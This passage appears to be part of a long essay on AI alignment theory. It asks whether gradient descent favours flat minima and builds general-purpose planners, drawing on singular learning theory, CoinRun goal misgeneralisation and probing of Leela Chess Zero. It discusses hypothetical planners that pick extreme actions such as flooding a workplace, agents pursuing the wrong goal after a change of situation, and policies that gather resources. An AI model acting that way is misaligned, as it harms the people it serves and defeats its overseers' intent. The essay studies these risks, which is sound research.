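Suppose the network fits every training example exactly, and the loss is half the squared error. Moving a weight by a small distance *d* changes the output by about slope × *d*, where the slope is the output's slope with respect to that weight. This raises the loss from 0 to about ½ × slope² × *d*². Near the bottom of a basin, the loss rises by ½λ*d*², so the curvature λ is the squared slope of the output. A minimum is therefore flat when the outputs on the training examples respond weakly to the weights.

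Adding up the curvature over all the weights gives a common measure of sharpness. Ma and Ying's bound is:

average squared slope in the inputs ≤ (size of first layer)² ÷ (size of smallest input)² × sharpness

The size of the first layer is the largest factor by which it can stretch an input. If that factor is 2, the smallest training input has length 10, and the sharpness is 25, then the average squared slope is at most 2²/10² × 25 = 1.

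The flatness comes from SGD. Near a minimum with curvature λ, each step of gradient descent multiplies the distance to the bottom by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate. If ηλ is more than 2, each step overshoots and lands further from the bottom. At a learning rate of 0.1, training therefore can't settle anywhere with a curvature above 20. The randomness of the batches makes settling even harder, and Ma and Ying's bounds get tighter with larger learning rates and smaller batches. They also trained networks to classify pictures of clothing and small photographs, and found a strong correlation between how much the outputs responded to changes in the weights and how much they responded to changes in the inputs.

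Their result extends a little way beyond the training inputs, because a slightly different input has the same effect as a slightly different first layer. To say something about performance on new data, they assume that almost all new inputs lie close to some training input. If a new input lies within a distance δ of one with probability at least 1 − ε, their bound on the average squared error is roughly

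*n*^(1/*k*) × δ² + ε*M*²

Here *n* is the number of training examples, *k* depends on how strong a kind of stability the minimum has, and *M* is the largest value the outputs can take. The second term covers inputs far from all the training data, for which the proof allows the largest possible error.

So the theorem supports the critics, giving some reason to expect an evaluator to score similar situations similarly near its training data. Even there, the score can change sharply at individual examples, since an average squared slope of 1 over 10,000 examples is compatible with a slope of 100 at one of them. It is also unclear what counts as a small change of input for a language model. Replacing "France" with "Greece" in a question about capitals changes only one word, but a good model should change its answer completely.

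Gatmiry, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Bias via Global Convergence of Sharpness Minimization*, proved a stronger result for a narrower class of networks, two-layer networks trained by SGD with random noise added to the correct answers. They showed that, with certain activation functions (the non-linear function that each neuron applies) and at least as many input dimensions as training examples, training ends up arbitrarily close to the flattest solution. That solution is simple, because every neuron in it responds to the training data in the same way.

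But a simple evaluator can still be a bad one. With w₃ at zero, the cauldron evaluator's score is perfectly smooth as spills increase because it doesn't change. An evaluator that lowered the score for spills, to reflect people's dislike of them, would have to be less smooth.

### A smooth score and a sudden change of plan

Even where the bound holds, it limits how fast a score changes, but a planner outputs the plan with the highest score.

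Suppose a model decides how many days, from 0 to 10, to shut a factory for repairs. A quick patch takes about one day and a full rebuild takes about nine, while anything in between leaves the rebuild half finished. A sensor reports the wear on the machines as a number *x* between 0 and 1. The model scores a shutdown of *a* days as:

V(*x*, *a*) = e^(−(*a*−1)²/2) + (0.9 + 0.2*x*) × e^(−(*a*−9)²/2)

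This describes two smooth hills, centred on one day and nine days. Only the second depends on the wear, and its height changes slowly.

| Wear | Score of one-day patch | Score of nine-day rebuild | Chosen shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 1.000 | 0.980 | 1 day |
| 0.49 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 1 day |
| 0.51 | 1.000 | 1.002 | 9 days |
| 0.60 | 1.000 | 1.020 | 9 days |

When the wear rises from 0.49 to 0.51, no plan's score changes by more than 0.004, but the shutdown lengthens from one day to nine. If the wear never rose above 0.4 in training, nobody would have seen the model choose the rebuild.

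If the best plan leads by a margin *m*, and no score changes by more than *L* per unit of *x*, smoothness guarantees that the plan stays best until *x* has moved by at least *m*/(2*L*). (The 2 allows for the leader's score falling while a rival's rises.) At a wear of 0.40, the margin is 0.02 and *L* is 0.2, so the choice is guaranteed to hold for a move of 0.05, and it actually holds for 0.10. With a margin of 0.5, it would be guaranteed for a move of 1.25, which is more than the sensor's whole range. A critic can reasonably hope that sensible plans usually win by wide margins. However, the guarantee covers only plans already in the comparison, and a new option might score higher than the old winner as soon as it appears.

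This also weakens Belrose and Pope's argument about sudden turns. A planner whose scores all change slowly can still change its behaviour abruptly. The preference for slowly changing functions also isn't a fixed property of neural networks. In his review, Pope was surprised by research showing that developers can remove it by changing the activation function, and that the resulting networks still work well, or even better, on some tasks.

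Small differences can also grow over repeated steps, because each action changes the situation the model responds to next. If each step multiplies a small difference by 1.2, a difference of 0.01 becomes 0.06 after 10 steps and 2.4 after 30. If each step multiplies it by 0.9, it shrinks to 0.0004 after 30. A bound on the slope is therefore much more reassuring over a long task if it keeps this factor below 1. The bound also stops applying once the difference has led the model into situations far from its training data.

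### Does flatness measure the right thing?

An older problem with using flatness to predict anything about behaviour is that one can make a network's minimum arbitrarily sharper without changing what the network computes. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) showed this for networks of rectifier units (ReLUs), which pass on positive numbers unchanged and turn negative numbers into zero. In such a network, multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 leaves every output the same.

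A network with two weights shows the effect on sharpness. Let the output be w₂ × ReLU(w₁*x*), with a single training example where *x* = 1 and the correct output is 1. Any positive pair with w₁w₂ = 1 fits it exactly, and all these pairs compute the same function. The sharpness, w₁² + w₂², is 2 when both weights are 1 but about 10,000 when w₁ is 100 and w₂ is 0.01. So two planners could choose identical plans in every situation even though one is 5,000 times sharper than the other.

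Researchers often correct for this by rescaling the weights to a standard size before they measure flatness. *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) argues that other rescalings, such as those of individual neurons, can still change the measured flatness, and says the general problem is unsolved.

Ma and Ying's bound still holds in the example because it includes the size of the first layer. The true slope in *x* is always 1. The bound on the squared slope is 2 for the balanced pair and about 100 million for the unbalanced one, which is correct but too loose to be useful. Ma and Ying reply that SGD doesn't find such unbalanced networks in practice, because training roughly preserves the balance between layers. When they trained a network on the clothing pictures, the size of its first layer rose from 1.03 to 2.27 over 50,000 steps and had almost stopped growing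 by the end.

Rescaling shows that a sharp network can behave well, but critics of the planner argument need to show that flat networks do. Wen, Li and Ma tested this in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization* (NeurIPS 2023). Their inputs are strings of 1s and −1s, and the correct answer is the product of the first two numbers. They proved that for two-layer ReLU networks without biases (constants that a neuron adds to its input), all the flattest solutions generalise well, given enough examples.

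This result no longer holds if the first layer has biases. One of the flattest solutions then has a separate neuron for each training example and outputs zero for every other string. With 100 training examples of length 30, it would give the right answer for only 100 of about a billion possible strings. Another solution uses only four active neurons and is right on every string, but it is equally flat because sharpness depends only on how the network responds at the training examples.

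In Wen and colleagues' experiments, the networks with biases failed to generalise when trained with an algorithm designed to seek flat minima. Networks with a simplified form of layer normalisation, which rescales the neurons' outputs, also have flat solutions that memorise, but there the algorithm found a solution that generalised. Something other than flatness must have led it to that solution, and Wen and colleagues leave open what it was.

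SGD may not even seek flatness. In *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?*, Xu, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) calculated exactly which minima SGD tends toward in a deep linear network. This network multiplies its input by several tables of weights in a row, and the answers it is trained on contain random noise. Infinitely many weight settings reach the lowest loss, and SGD tends toward those where the gradient varies least from batch to batch. These are also the flattest if the noise is equal in all the outputs, but if some outputs are much noisier than others, SGD can settle in an arbitrarily sharp minimum even though flatter ones exist.

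Xu and colleagues saw the same tendency in small non-linear networks, including transformers, which most language models use. They suggest it could matter for language, because words like "the" are easy to predict while nouns and verbs are not, which makes the noise very uneven. Their theory covers small learning rates, and they say the effect might disappear at very large ones. This is compatible with Ma and Ying's stability argument, in which the upper limit on sharpness rises as the learning rate falls. How flat a trained network is therefore depends on its data and training settings, so "gradient descent finds broad basins" is at best a rule of thumb.

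### Bad solutions close to the path

The critics' best experimental evidence is about which solutions training avoids. In *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019) trained a small network to separate two classes of points that spiral around each other. After every ten passes through the training data, they searched near the current weights for a bad solution, using a "poisoned" loss that rewarded the network for fitting the training data and for getting other points wrong.

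Huang and colleagues found bad solutions close to every point they tried along SGD's path. These networks were almost perfect on the training data but less than 53% accurate on the test data (guessing would get 50%). SGD itself ended at a network with 98.5% test accuracy. On photographs of house numbers, ordinary training reached 97.1% test accuracy and poisoned training 28.2%, although both networks classified every training image correctly. They estimated that the good basins for this task were larger than the bad ones by a factor of at least 10 to the power of 10,000.

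Belrose and Pope cite this experiment against the argument that training will probably produce a bad network because so many bad networks are possible. It is good evidence, because there are bad networks nearby and SGD doesn't find them, even though the developers do nothing to steer it away.

SGD can miss good solutions for the same reason. Huang and colleagues also built a task in which the sensible boundary was a circle through a very narrow gap between two rings of points. That circle would have been a sharp solution, and SGD instead found odd boundaries that picked out individual points but stayed far from most of the others.

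The breadth of a basin also depends on the dataset used to measure the loss. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) trained networks on different fractions of MNIST, a set of 60,000 images of handwritten digits. A network trained on all the images also fits any 1% of them, and it does far better on new digits than a network trained on that 1% alone. Yet when the researchers measured the loss on the small set, the network trained on less data had the larger basin. More data shrinks both basins, but it shrinks that network's basin faster. Similarly, training without any spills left w₃ free in the cauldron example.

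### What a test set can and can't settle

Huang and colleagues draw their test points from the same spiral as their training points. They say a network generalises when it does well on new examples from the same distribution, meaning the same source with the same mix of cases. Pope also assumes that the test data come from the same distribution as the training data when he argues that a flat basin should contain good solutions for both.

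Suppose a network makes errors on 1.5% of cases from the training distribution. If no kind of case is more than *r* times as common at deployment as in training, the error rate at deployment is at most *r* × 1.5%. For *r* = 10, this is 15%. But a new option such as the flood never occurs in training, so no value of *r* is large enough, and the test result puts no limit on errors in such cases.

Searching over plans makes the problem worse, because the test score averages over many cases, while a planner acts only on the highest-scoring plan.

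This doesn't mean that networks usually fail in new situations. Belrose and Pope point to work by John Miller and colleagues, who found that good results in training predict good results on test sets that look fairly different, across many tasks and network designs. But this is only an observed pattern, and how well it holds must depend on how different the new situation is.

### The agent that ran past the coin

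A well-known example of the difference comes from CoinRun, a simple video game. As described in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the player starts at the far left of each level and has to get past obstacles to reach a single coin at the far right. Touching an obstacle ends the level, and collecting the coin gives the only reward.

For *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained agents on this game, then moved the coin to random places. The agents still got past the obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Getting the coin and going to the right-hand end had earned the same reward during training, so the training score didn't favour getting the coin. The reward was correct, which is why *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) uses CoinRun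 to argue that specifying a goal perfectly isn't enough.

In a later study, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps got the randomly placed coin in 59.13% of levels. A baseline agent got it in 55.50%, since a player crossing the level often runs into the coin by chance. The trained agent didn't seek out the coin and kept moving to the right after passing it. Its slightly higher rate may only reflect its skill at staying alive.

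The failure was easy to fix. Langosco and colleagues found that it became rarer as they placed the coin at random in more of the training levels. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay noted that doing so in a couple of percent of levels was enough, even though the agent could in principle have learned countless strange rules that also fitted those levels. In a replication for *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level learned to collect coins anywhere. These results support the critics' view that training tends to find the natural rule once the data distinguish it from the alternatives. Work on the problem continues, for example in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) and *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

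CoinRun is weak evidence about extreme actions. Running past a coin is a mild mistake, and the agent may have learned a habit of going right without comparing any plans. The experiment does show that ordinary training can produce a competent agent that does the wrong thing when the situation changes. A preference for broad basins wouldn't obviously have helped, because "go right" is at least as simple a rule as "get the coin". The remedy also depended on the researchers knowing to vary the coin's position. A developer who has never thought of flooding the workplace won't include it in the training data, but a planner with a wide enough search might still find it.

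## Would training build a general planner, and would it occupy a broad basin?

An agent can plan its way to flooding the workplace only if it contains a planner. Nobody programs a planner into an ordinary neural network, so gradient descent would have to build it. The reachability argument seems to make this unlikely, because a planner sounds intricate and therefore likely to occupy a narrow basin. Some alignment researchers argue instead that a preference for broad basins would favour planners, because a planner is a compact way to behave well in many situations and compact solutions leave more weights free to vary.

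### One procedure in place of many answers

Hubinger and colleagues made this compression argument in 2019. Some tasks require very complicated behaviour, but training tends to favour simple solutions. A network can produce complicated behaviour with a simple solution by storing a procedure for working out what to do instead of storing all the answers.

Their example is a single long maze. Suppose the route through it has 10,000 left-or-right turns, so that storing the route takes 10,000 bits. If a general maze-solving program takes only 5,000 bits, a learner biased toward short descriptions will learn the program. It can then solve every other maze, although it trained on only one. In tic-tac-toe, by contrast, a few simple rules give perfect play, so a planner would save no bits.

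Hubinger and colleagues also ask where optimisation does the most good. Let *P* be the bits of optimisation that training supplies, and *N* the number of situations the network will meet, each of which needs completely different behaviour. Let *x* be the bits of search that the finished network performs in each situation, and *f*(*x*) the bits that training must use up to build a network capable of this. The total optimisation that benefits each situation is

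(*P* − *f*(*x*)) / *N* + *x*

Training divides its remaining bits among all *N* situations, while a planner applies all *x* bits to the situation at hand. Suppose training supplies a million bits, and each bit of run-time search takes 1,000 bits of training to build. With 100 situations, a network of pure habits gets 10,000 bits per situation and a pure planner gets 1,000. With 10,000 situations, the habits get only 100 bits each, but the planner still gets 1,000. The planner gets more bits per situation than the habits do once there are more than 1,000 situations.

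Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model, and one of its assumptions strongly favours planners. Real situations have much in common, so a habit learned in one often helps in thousands of others. The relevant count is therefore the number of unrelated habits a task requires, which could be small even for a varied task. The network's computing power also limits how large *x* can be.

### What a general-purpose planner would do

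In August 2022, John Wentworth described more fully the kind of planner he expects, which he calls general-purpose search. It takes a problem or goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that solves the problem or scores well on the goal.

Such a process is retargetable. A route-finder that can get from Los Angeles to Seattle can also find other routes, given a different start and destination. It is also recursive, because it can split the trip at Sacramento and treat each part as a new route-finding problem. Wentworth thinks even a network with a single final goal can therefore use a planner that accepts many goals, since each subproblem has its own goal.

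One difficulty for a general planner is that efficient planning relies on shortcuts, and different problems seem to need different ones. Wentworth replies that there are general methods for finding shortcuts. One is to ignore most of a problem's constraints, solve the easier problem that remains, and use the answer as a guide. If a maze had no walls, the shortest path would be a straight line, so a planner can first try the corridors that reduce the straight-line distance to the exit. Similarly, somebody planning a shopping trip might first look for a free hour and only later think about keeping the frozen food cold.

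He adds that shortcuts depend much more on the surroundings than on the goal. For example, checking the calendar first helps a busy person plan either a dentist's appointment or a holiday. A network could therefore learn a shortcut once and use it for many goals.

Wentworth expects a few general-purpose parts to need fewer weights than many specialised ones, so training would be more likely to find the general-purpose ones. If he's right, the same bias that keeps gradient descent away from fragile solutions would push it towards planners, and the reachability argument would support the opposite conclusion.

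### How volume depends on simplicity

Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed, makes the link between simplicity and volume more exact. It covers models in which many weight settings compute the same function, as happens in neural networks. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, give its central formula for volume. When ε is small,

V(ε) ≈ *c* × ε^λ × (log 1/ε)^(*m*−1)

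V(ε) is the volume of the weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. The constant *c* is positive and doesn't depend on ε, and the logarithm is natural. The exponent λ is the learning coefficient (the earlier formulas used the same letter for curvature), and *m* is a whole number called the multiplicity. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) gives a local version of the formula that counts only settings within some distance of a chosen setting, so each basin can have its own λ.

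In an ordinary bowl-shaped basin, the loss stays within ε of its minimum out to a distance proportional to √ε in each curved direction. With *k* such directions, the volume is proportional to ε^(*k*/2), so the exponent λ is *k*/2. Each weight the task constrains adds ½ to λ and completely free weights add nothing, so a lower λ means a broader basin.

The multiplicity *m* matters when valleys cross. The loss (w₁w₂)², for example, is low when either weight is near zero, so the low-loss region is shaped like a cross. Here λ is ½ and *m* is 2.

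Small differences in λ change the volume greatly. At ε = 0.001, if two solutions have the same *c* and *m* but one has a λ lower by 2, its volume is larger by a factor of 0.001⁻², or one million. In the bowl-shaped case, lowering λ by 2 means constraining just four fewer weights. Raising *m* by 1 multiplies the volume by only log 1,000, or about 7.

But *c* need not be the same. The two basins compared earlier, one half as wide as the other in each of 1,000 directions, both have a λ of 500, so the factor of about 10³⁰¹ between their volumes comes entirely from *c*. A difference of 2 in λ would outweigh this only if ε were below about 10⁻¹⁵⁰, far smaller than any difference in loss that matters in practice. In *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, Dmitry Vaintrob similarly cautions against relying too heavily on the limit in which λ dominates.

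Volume does measure a kind of compactness. Urdshals and colleagues describe a code that uses fewer bits to specify solutions with more volume, saving about 20 bits for a million times the volume. They also estimated λ at different points in training for Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. Models with higher estimates tended to be harder to compress. When they were compressed by storing each weight less precisely, the relationship was close to linear over much of training.

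Whether a planner is compact in this sense is a separate question, because program length only partly determines λ. *Geometry of Program Synthesis* sketched a link between program length and λ in 2021. Murfet and Troiani (2025), in *Programs as Singularities*, went further by imagining a computer that sometimes misreads the program it is running. They showed that the pattern of errors that spoil the output controls the shape of the loss around that program. The loss is flatter around a program that corrects its own errors as it runs, and it can have different shapes around two programs that always give the same answers.

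This could put planners at a disadvantage. An error in the routine that compares plans could spoil every choice the network makes, whereas an error in one entry of a table of stored answers spoils only that answer. A planner may therefore need fewer weights than the table but need each to be more precise, which would shrink *c* even as λ falls.

### Has anyone measured λ for a planner?

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of λ for a network known to plan. Exact values are known only for a few simple kinds of network. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) derives upper bounds for another kind. Urdshals and colleagues acknowledge that the true value is unknown for large transformers.

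The closest measurements come from Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*. They trained networks to move a mouse to a piece of cheese on an 11-by-11 grid. The cheese was in the top-left corner in some episodes and could be anywhere in the others. The networks typically learned three policies in turn, switching fairly suddenly from one to the next.

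| Policy | Average estimate of λ |
|---|---|
| Move up or left at random | 28 |
| Head for the top-left corner, through the cheese if it is on the way | 126 |
| Go straight to the cheese, wherever it is | 329 |

The averages come from 25 networks. The most general of the three policies has the highest λ, so it is the most complex by this measure. The networks learned it anyway because it earned more reward.

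Elliott and colleagues explain such changes with an idealised learner that starts with a spread of possible weights and shifts probability towards those that do well. After *n* episodes, it favours the policy with the smallest sum of two terms, *n* times the average shortfall in reward and λ times log *n*. It switches to the more complex policy when *n*/log *n* exceeds the difference in λ divided by the difference in reward. For a λ difference of 200 and a reward difference of 0.1, the switch comes after about 20,000 episodes. In this model, a preference for broad basins would delay a complex policy, but enough experience would overcome that preference. Elliott and colleagues say that the exact relationship between this learner and SGD is still an open problem.

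These results don't test the compression argument directly, because the three policies earn different rewards and the argument is about a planner and a set of habits that perform equally well. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, emphasise that two networks can do equally well on their training data while computing their answers in essentially different ways. A proper test would estimate λ for two such networks, one that plans and one that doesn't. Elliott and colleagues didn't check whether their networks compared routes internally, and a network can walk towards visible cheese on an open grid without planning.

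One detail does fit the compression argument. After the networks had learned to go straight to the cheese, the estimate of λ gradually fell even though their behaviour hardly changed. SGD seems to have kept moving towards simpler ways of doing the same thing.

Elliott and colleagues also suggest that simplicity could favour worrying behaviour. If gathering resources helps in many environments, a policy that always gathers them might be simpler to represent than one tailored to each environment. Training might then select the simpler policy even if it earned somewhat less reward. They don't report an experiment testing this.

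### Search has to fit in the budget

In *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* (2022), Ivan Vendrov argues that the compression argument uses the wrong notion of simplicity. The usual measure, Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that performs a task, and it ignores how long that program takes to run. Bogosort is an extreme example. It sorts a list by shuffling it at random until it is in order. It is probably the shortest sorting program, but it needs about 3.6 million shuffles on average to sort ten items.

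Vendrov thinks that human programmers overrate search because they care about short programs. Their time is more valuable than computer time, so they often write a simple objective and let the machine try possibilities. Gradient descent instead adjusts the weights of a network whose amount of computation is fixed in advance, to find the best approximate answer within that limit. Vendrov gives the example of a network with at most 50 sequential steps, 100 million multiplications and additions per step, and 100 kilobytes of memory for intermediate results.

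Suppose such a network searches through five-action plans with ten options for each action, or 100,000 plans in all. If scoring a plan takes 10,000 operations, scoring all of them takes a billion, a fifth of the network's total of five billion. Holding them all in memory would leave one byte for each plan. With a sixth action, there are a million plans, and scoring them takes twice the network's total operations.

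Computation the network uses for search is unavailable for other purposes, such as recognising the situation more accurately and recalling what usually works. Vendrov therefore expects gradient descent to favour something like a diffuse bundle of habits over an explicit search. Hubinger and colleagues had already noted that a penalty on running time would disfavour planners. But ordinary training gives the network a fixed amount of computation and doesn't penalise using all of it, so it disfavours search only if something else makes better use of the same computation.

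*Searching for Search* adds a difficulty specific to transformers. Information passes through a fixed sequence of layers, and each layer normally has its own weights. A computer program can store one scoring routine and call it a thousand times, but a transformer that needs the routine at ten different depths has to learn it ten times. If the routine takes a million weights, the ten copies constrain ten million, which removes much of the saving that was supposed to make planners compact.

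Vendrov allows several exceptions:

- **Tasks with few shortcuts.** In randomly generated mazes, habits don't help much, so search costs little compared with the alternatives. He expects the preference for simplicity to matter there and the network to learn a real search.
- **Control.** A thermostat compares the current temperature with the desired one and acts on the difference, without considering any alternatives. Gradient descent might well produce elaborate controllers that pursue goals in this way. Vendrov suspects that controllers are less likely than searchers to fail catastrophically at a given level of capability, but he isn't sure.
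- **Information bottlenecks.** Evolution has to fit the instructions for a brain into DNA, which favours compact designs. Gradient descent sets every weight directly. Future training methods could still introduce a bottleneck, for example if many computers trained a network together over slow connections.

### Wentworth's reply

Wentworth answered that trying possible actions and evaluating their consequences is only the crudest form of search. His account of general-purpose search, partly a response to Vendrov, describes shortcuts that avoid long lists of plans. For example, if every six-action plan passes through one of ten halfway points, a planner can solve the two halves separately. Each half has 1,000 possible versions, so across the ten halfway points the planner has to score at most 20,000 half-plans instead of a million full plans. At 10,000 operations each, that uses 4% of Vendrov's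 budget.

Vendrov pointed out that familiar search algorithms still evaluate millions of candidates on realistic problems, while people may consider only a few dozen. He called human reasoning "not very search-like". He also thought that Wentworth's definition of search would cover Gauss–Jordan elimination, which solves a set of equations directly without trying any candidates, and that it would be strange to call this search.

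Much of this disagreement is about what counts as search. In the flooded workplace example, the outcome depends mainly on whether the process can accept an unfamiliar option and prefer it because it scores well, whether the network scores a million plans or reaches the flood by breaking the problem into parts. Wentworth's kind of planner could do this with a modest amount of computation. Vendrov's objection still makes exhaustive search unlikely in a single pass through a network. It also removes one reason for expecting planners, because a short program is no longer enough.

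### Short in whose language?

Vendrov also doubted that gradient descent favours short descriptions. He believes that large networks generalise because training finds functions with a small norm, roughly a measure of their size. A commenter replied that simple behaviours fill more of weight space even if gradient descent does not itself favour short descriptions. Vendrov said this needs further assumptions. His counterexample is a model consisting of a single square table of weights. For nearly every random table, no description of what the model does is shorter than the table itself, so complicated behaviours fill nearly all of this model's weight space.

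In *From SLT to AIT* (2025), Lucius Bushnaq partly reconciles the two views. He considers an idealised learner that starts by treating all weight settings in some region as equally likely. Its total prediction error is at most that of any good predictor the network can represent, plus a small tolerance and the number of bits needed to locate that predictor in weight space. This number is the logarithm of the ratio of the region's volume to the predictor's volume. The network can represent only functions it has the time and memory to compute, so the calculation includes Vendrov's budget.

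Volume thus acts like a description length, but the programming language is the network's architecture. A planner that takes 50 lines of Python could take a very long description in a transformer if each reuse of a routine needs a new copy. Bushnaq conjectures that some architectures are biased towards nearly the same solutions as a learner that favours short programs with limited running time. He thinks this is probably false for networks in general. It may hold for networks that can imitate a general-purpose computer, such as transformers that write out intermediate steps, but he hasn't been able to prove it.

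### The exchange with Belrose

Wentworth later agreed, in a comment on Belrose and Pope's essay against counting arguments, that the essay refutes a common but mediocre version of the argument. He thought the sound version relies on compression or singular learning theory. On this version, networks would develop a general-purpose planner with a separate place for a goal for the same reason that large networks generalise instead of memorising.

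Belrose replied that this seemed confused or plainly wrong. She asked for a rigorous definition of "search" and an explanation of why search would be compact in the sense that matters for neural networks. She thought that, to the extent that one can make the idea coherent, networks are biased either away from search or only towards harmless kinds of it.

Wentworth conceded that nobody understands general-purpose search well enough to define its mechanism rigorously, or understands either search or the biases of networks well enough to turn the compression argument into a proof. He was also "pretty skeptical", though with low confidence, that internal general-purpose search is compact in current architectures. This is one reason he expects most of the extreme risk from AI to come from future architectures that differ in important ways. But he argued that the concept is not useless just because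 it lacks a formal definition, since every science began without formal definitions.

He added that models at the time could already do some general-purpose search outside the network by imitating how people think aloud, though not very well. Writing out steps gets around the fixed number of layers, because the model can reuse the same weights at every step and read back its earlier results. The budget objection is therefore much weaker for a model that reasons at length before it answers.

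### What a separate goal costs

A retargetable planner needs one part of the network to represent the goal and a separate part to find plans for whatever goal it receives. Belrose and Pope argue that such "goal slots" are inefficient. Engineers generally get better results by training a whole network for a particular task than by assembling it from reusable parts. A planner that works for any goal would use capacity on goals that never come up.

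Whether a general planner takes fewer weights than specialised habits depends on how many goals the network has to serve. Suppose the planner takes 900 weights plus 10 for each goal, while the habits take 200 weights per goal. For one goal, the planner takes 910 weights and the habits take 200. For five goals, the planner is slightly smaller, at 950 weights to 1,000. But if a transformer has to learn the planner separately at four depths, the planner takes 3,600 weights plus 10 per goal, and it isn't smaller until there are 19 goals. Habits that work for several goals would raise that number further.

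Wentworth answered that evolution also shaped whole organisms by their overall performance, yet they ended up highly modular, with distinct parts doing distinct jobs. *Searching for Search* offers a reason gradient descent might also produce modular networks. When every part of a network depends on every other, a change that improves one thing tends to break something else, whereas training can improve a separate part while the rest keep working. Belrose had looked into modularity and found the concept too vague to be useful.

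Recursion is probably the best argument for a separable goal. A network that plans long trips or writes large programs works through thousands of subgoals, even if its developers train it on one kind of task. But many of these subgoals are similar, and specialised habits may handle them well.

### Building a planner in small steps

Even if a planner were compact and had a broad basin, training would still have to reach it. Hubinger and colleagues point out that gradient descent needs a path along which performance improves more or less steadily. An optimisation algorithm may need much of its machinery in place before it improves performance at all. For example, a routine that generates plans and a routine that scores them are of little use without each other.

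*Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?* gives an example of a function that is simple to specify but hard for gradient descent to find. A network receives a list of ones and zeros and must determine whether a hidden subset of them contains an odd number of ones. If the list has 100 entries, 100 bits are enough to specify the subset, and simple algebra can find it from slightly more than 100 examples, but neural networks struggle to learn it. If the subset has 50 entries, a guess that includes only 49 of them gives the right answer half the time on random lists, no better than a guess that includes none. Gradient descent therefore has almost no slope to follow. Bushnaq replied that he had never claimed that networks can learn everything a human could work out.

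Planning is probably easier to learn gradually. A network that compares two options one step ahead will often do better than one that compares none, and looking two steps ahead may help further. Training could also begin with habits that suggest good actions and only later add a comparison between the best few. Whether real training follows such a path has to be tested, and researchers have begun looking for signs of it inside networks trained on chess and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban.

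## What search has been found inside trained networks?

Researchers who look for a planner inside a network study its activations, the numbers its neurons produce while it processes an input. Unlike the weights, these change from one input to the next. If a chess network works out its next few moves before choosing one, some of its activations should represent those moves. Researchers have found activations like this in networks that play chess, solve Sokoban puzzles and write rhymes. There is less evidence that these networks compare several plans.

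### How to test for a hidden plan

One way to look for search is to train a probe, a small model that predicts something from the network's activations, such as the move the network will play two turns later. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain information about that move. But a flexible probe can also succeed by learning to work out the move itself, so researchers often train a second probe on a network with random weights and check that the second probe does much worse.

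A probe can accurately find information in a network without proving that the network uses it. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the example of a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict its outputs far in advance, but the model needs no plan to produce them.

Researchers test what the network uses by changing some activations while it runs and watching the output. In activation patching, they run the network on two slightly different inputs and copy an activation from one run into the other. In ablation, they set an activation or a connection to zero. In steering, they push the activations in a chosen direction, for example away from the pattern typical of one rhyme and towards that of another.

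Look-ahead and search need different evidence. Look-ahead means representing future steps of one line of action, such as a knight sacrifice, the capture of the knight and then checkmate. Search means comparing that line with others and choosing by a score. The worry about extreme actions depends on search, because a planner picks an extreme action only if it scores higher than ordinary plans.

### Future moves in a chess network

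Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine that combines a neural network with a search program written by people. They removed the search program so that they could examine only the policy network, which gives every legal move a probability in a single pass. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters, and it processes each of the 64 squares much as a language model processes a word. Without the search program, it still has a rating of over 2600 on the chess website Lichess.

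To find positions where rules of thumb fail, they started with 900,000 puzzles that each have a single winning move. They discarded those that a weaker version of Leela could solve and kept only the remaining puzzles that the full network solved, which left about 22,500. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn takes it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. This is three moves, because each player's turn counts as one.

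For each puzzle, the researchers made a slightly different board, for example by removing one piece. They chose changes that strongly affected Leela's preferred move but had little effect on the weaker network. Then they patched activations from the changed board into Leela's run on the original, one square at a time.

In layer 10, patching the square where the third move would land (h4 in the example) reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average. Log odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio of a move's probability to the combined probability of all other moves, so this reduction would take a move from 50% to 13%. Patching the most sensitive other square in each puzzle, excluding the changed square and the first move's landing square, reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average, which would take a move from 50% to about 37%.

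Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that move information between positions. One head in layer 12 often carries information from the landing square of the third move back to that of the first. Cutting this one connection, out of about 1.5 million, reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles.

Other heads follow the way a particular piece moves. Jenner and colleagues counted 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks, spread fairly evenly through the layers. This fits the point in *Searching for Search* that a transformer has to relearn a routine at each depth where it needs it. In puzzles with longer solutions, the researchers blocked these heads from carrying information out of the third move's landing square, which should stop Leela from working out what the piece would do there. The log odds of the top move fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles.

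Finally, a probe predicted the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on a randomly initialised copy of Leela. Together, these results are strong evidence of look-ahead. But Jenner and colleagues examined only a single line of play and did not test whether Leela compares several. They also chose unusually complex positions, so the results don't show how often Leela looks ahead in an ordinary game.

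### Does Leela compare several lines?
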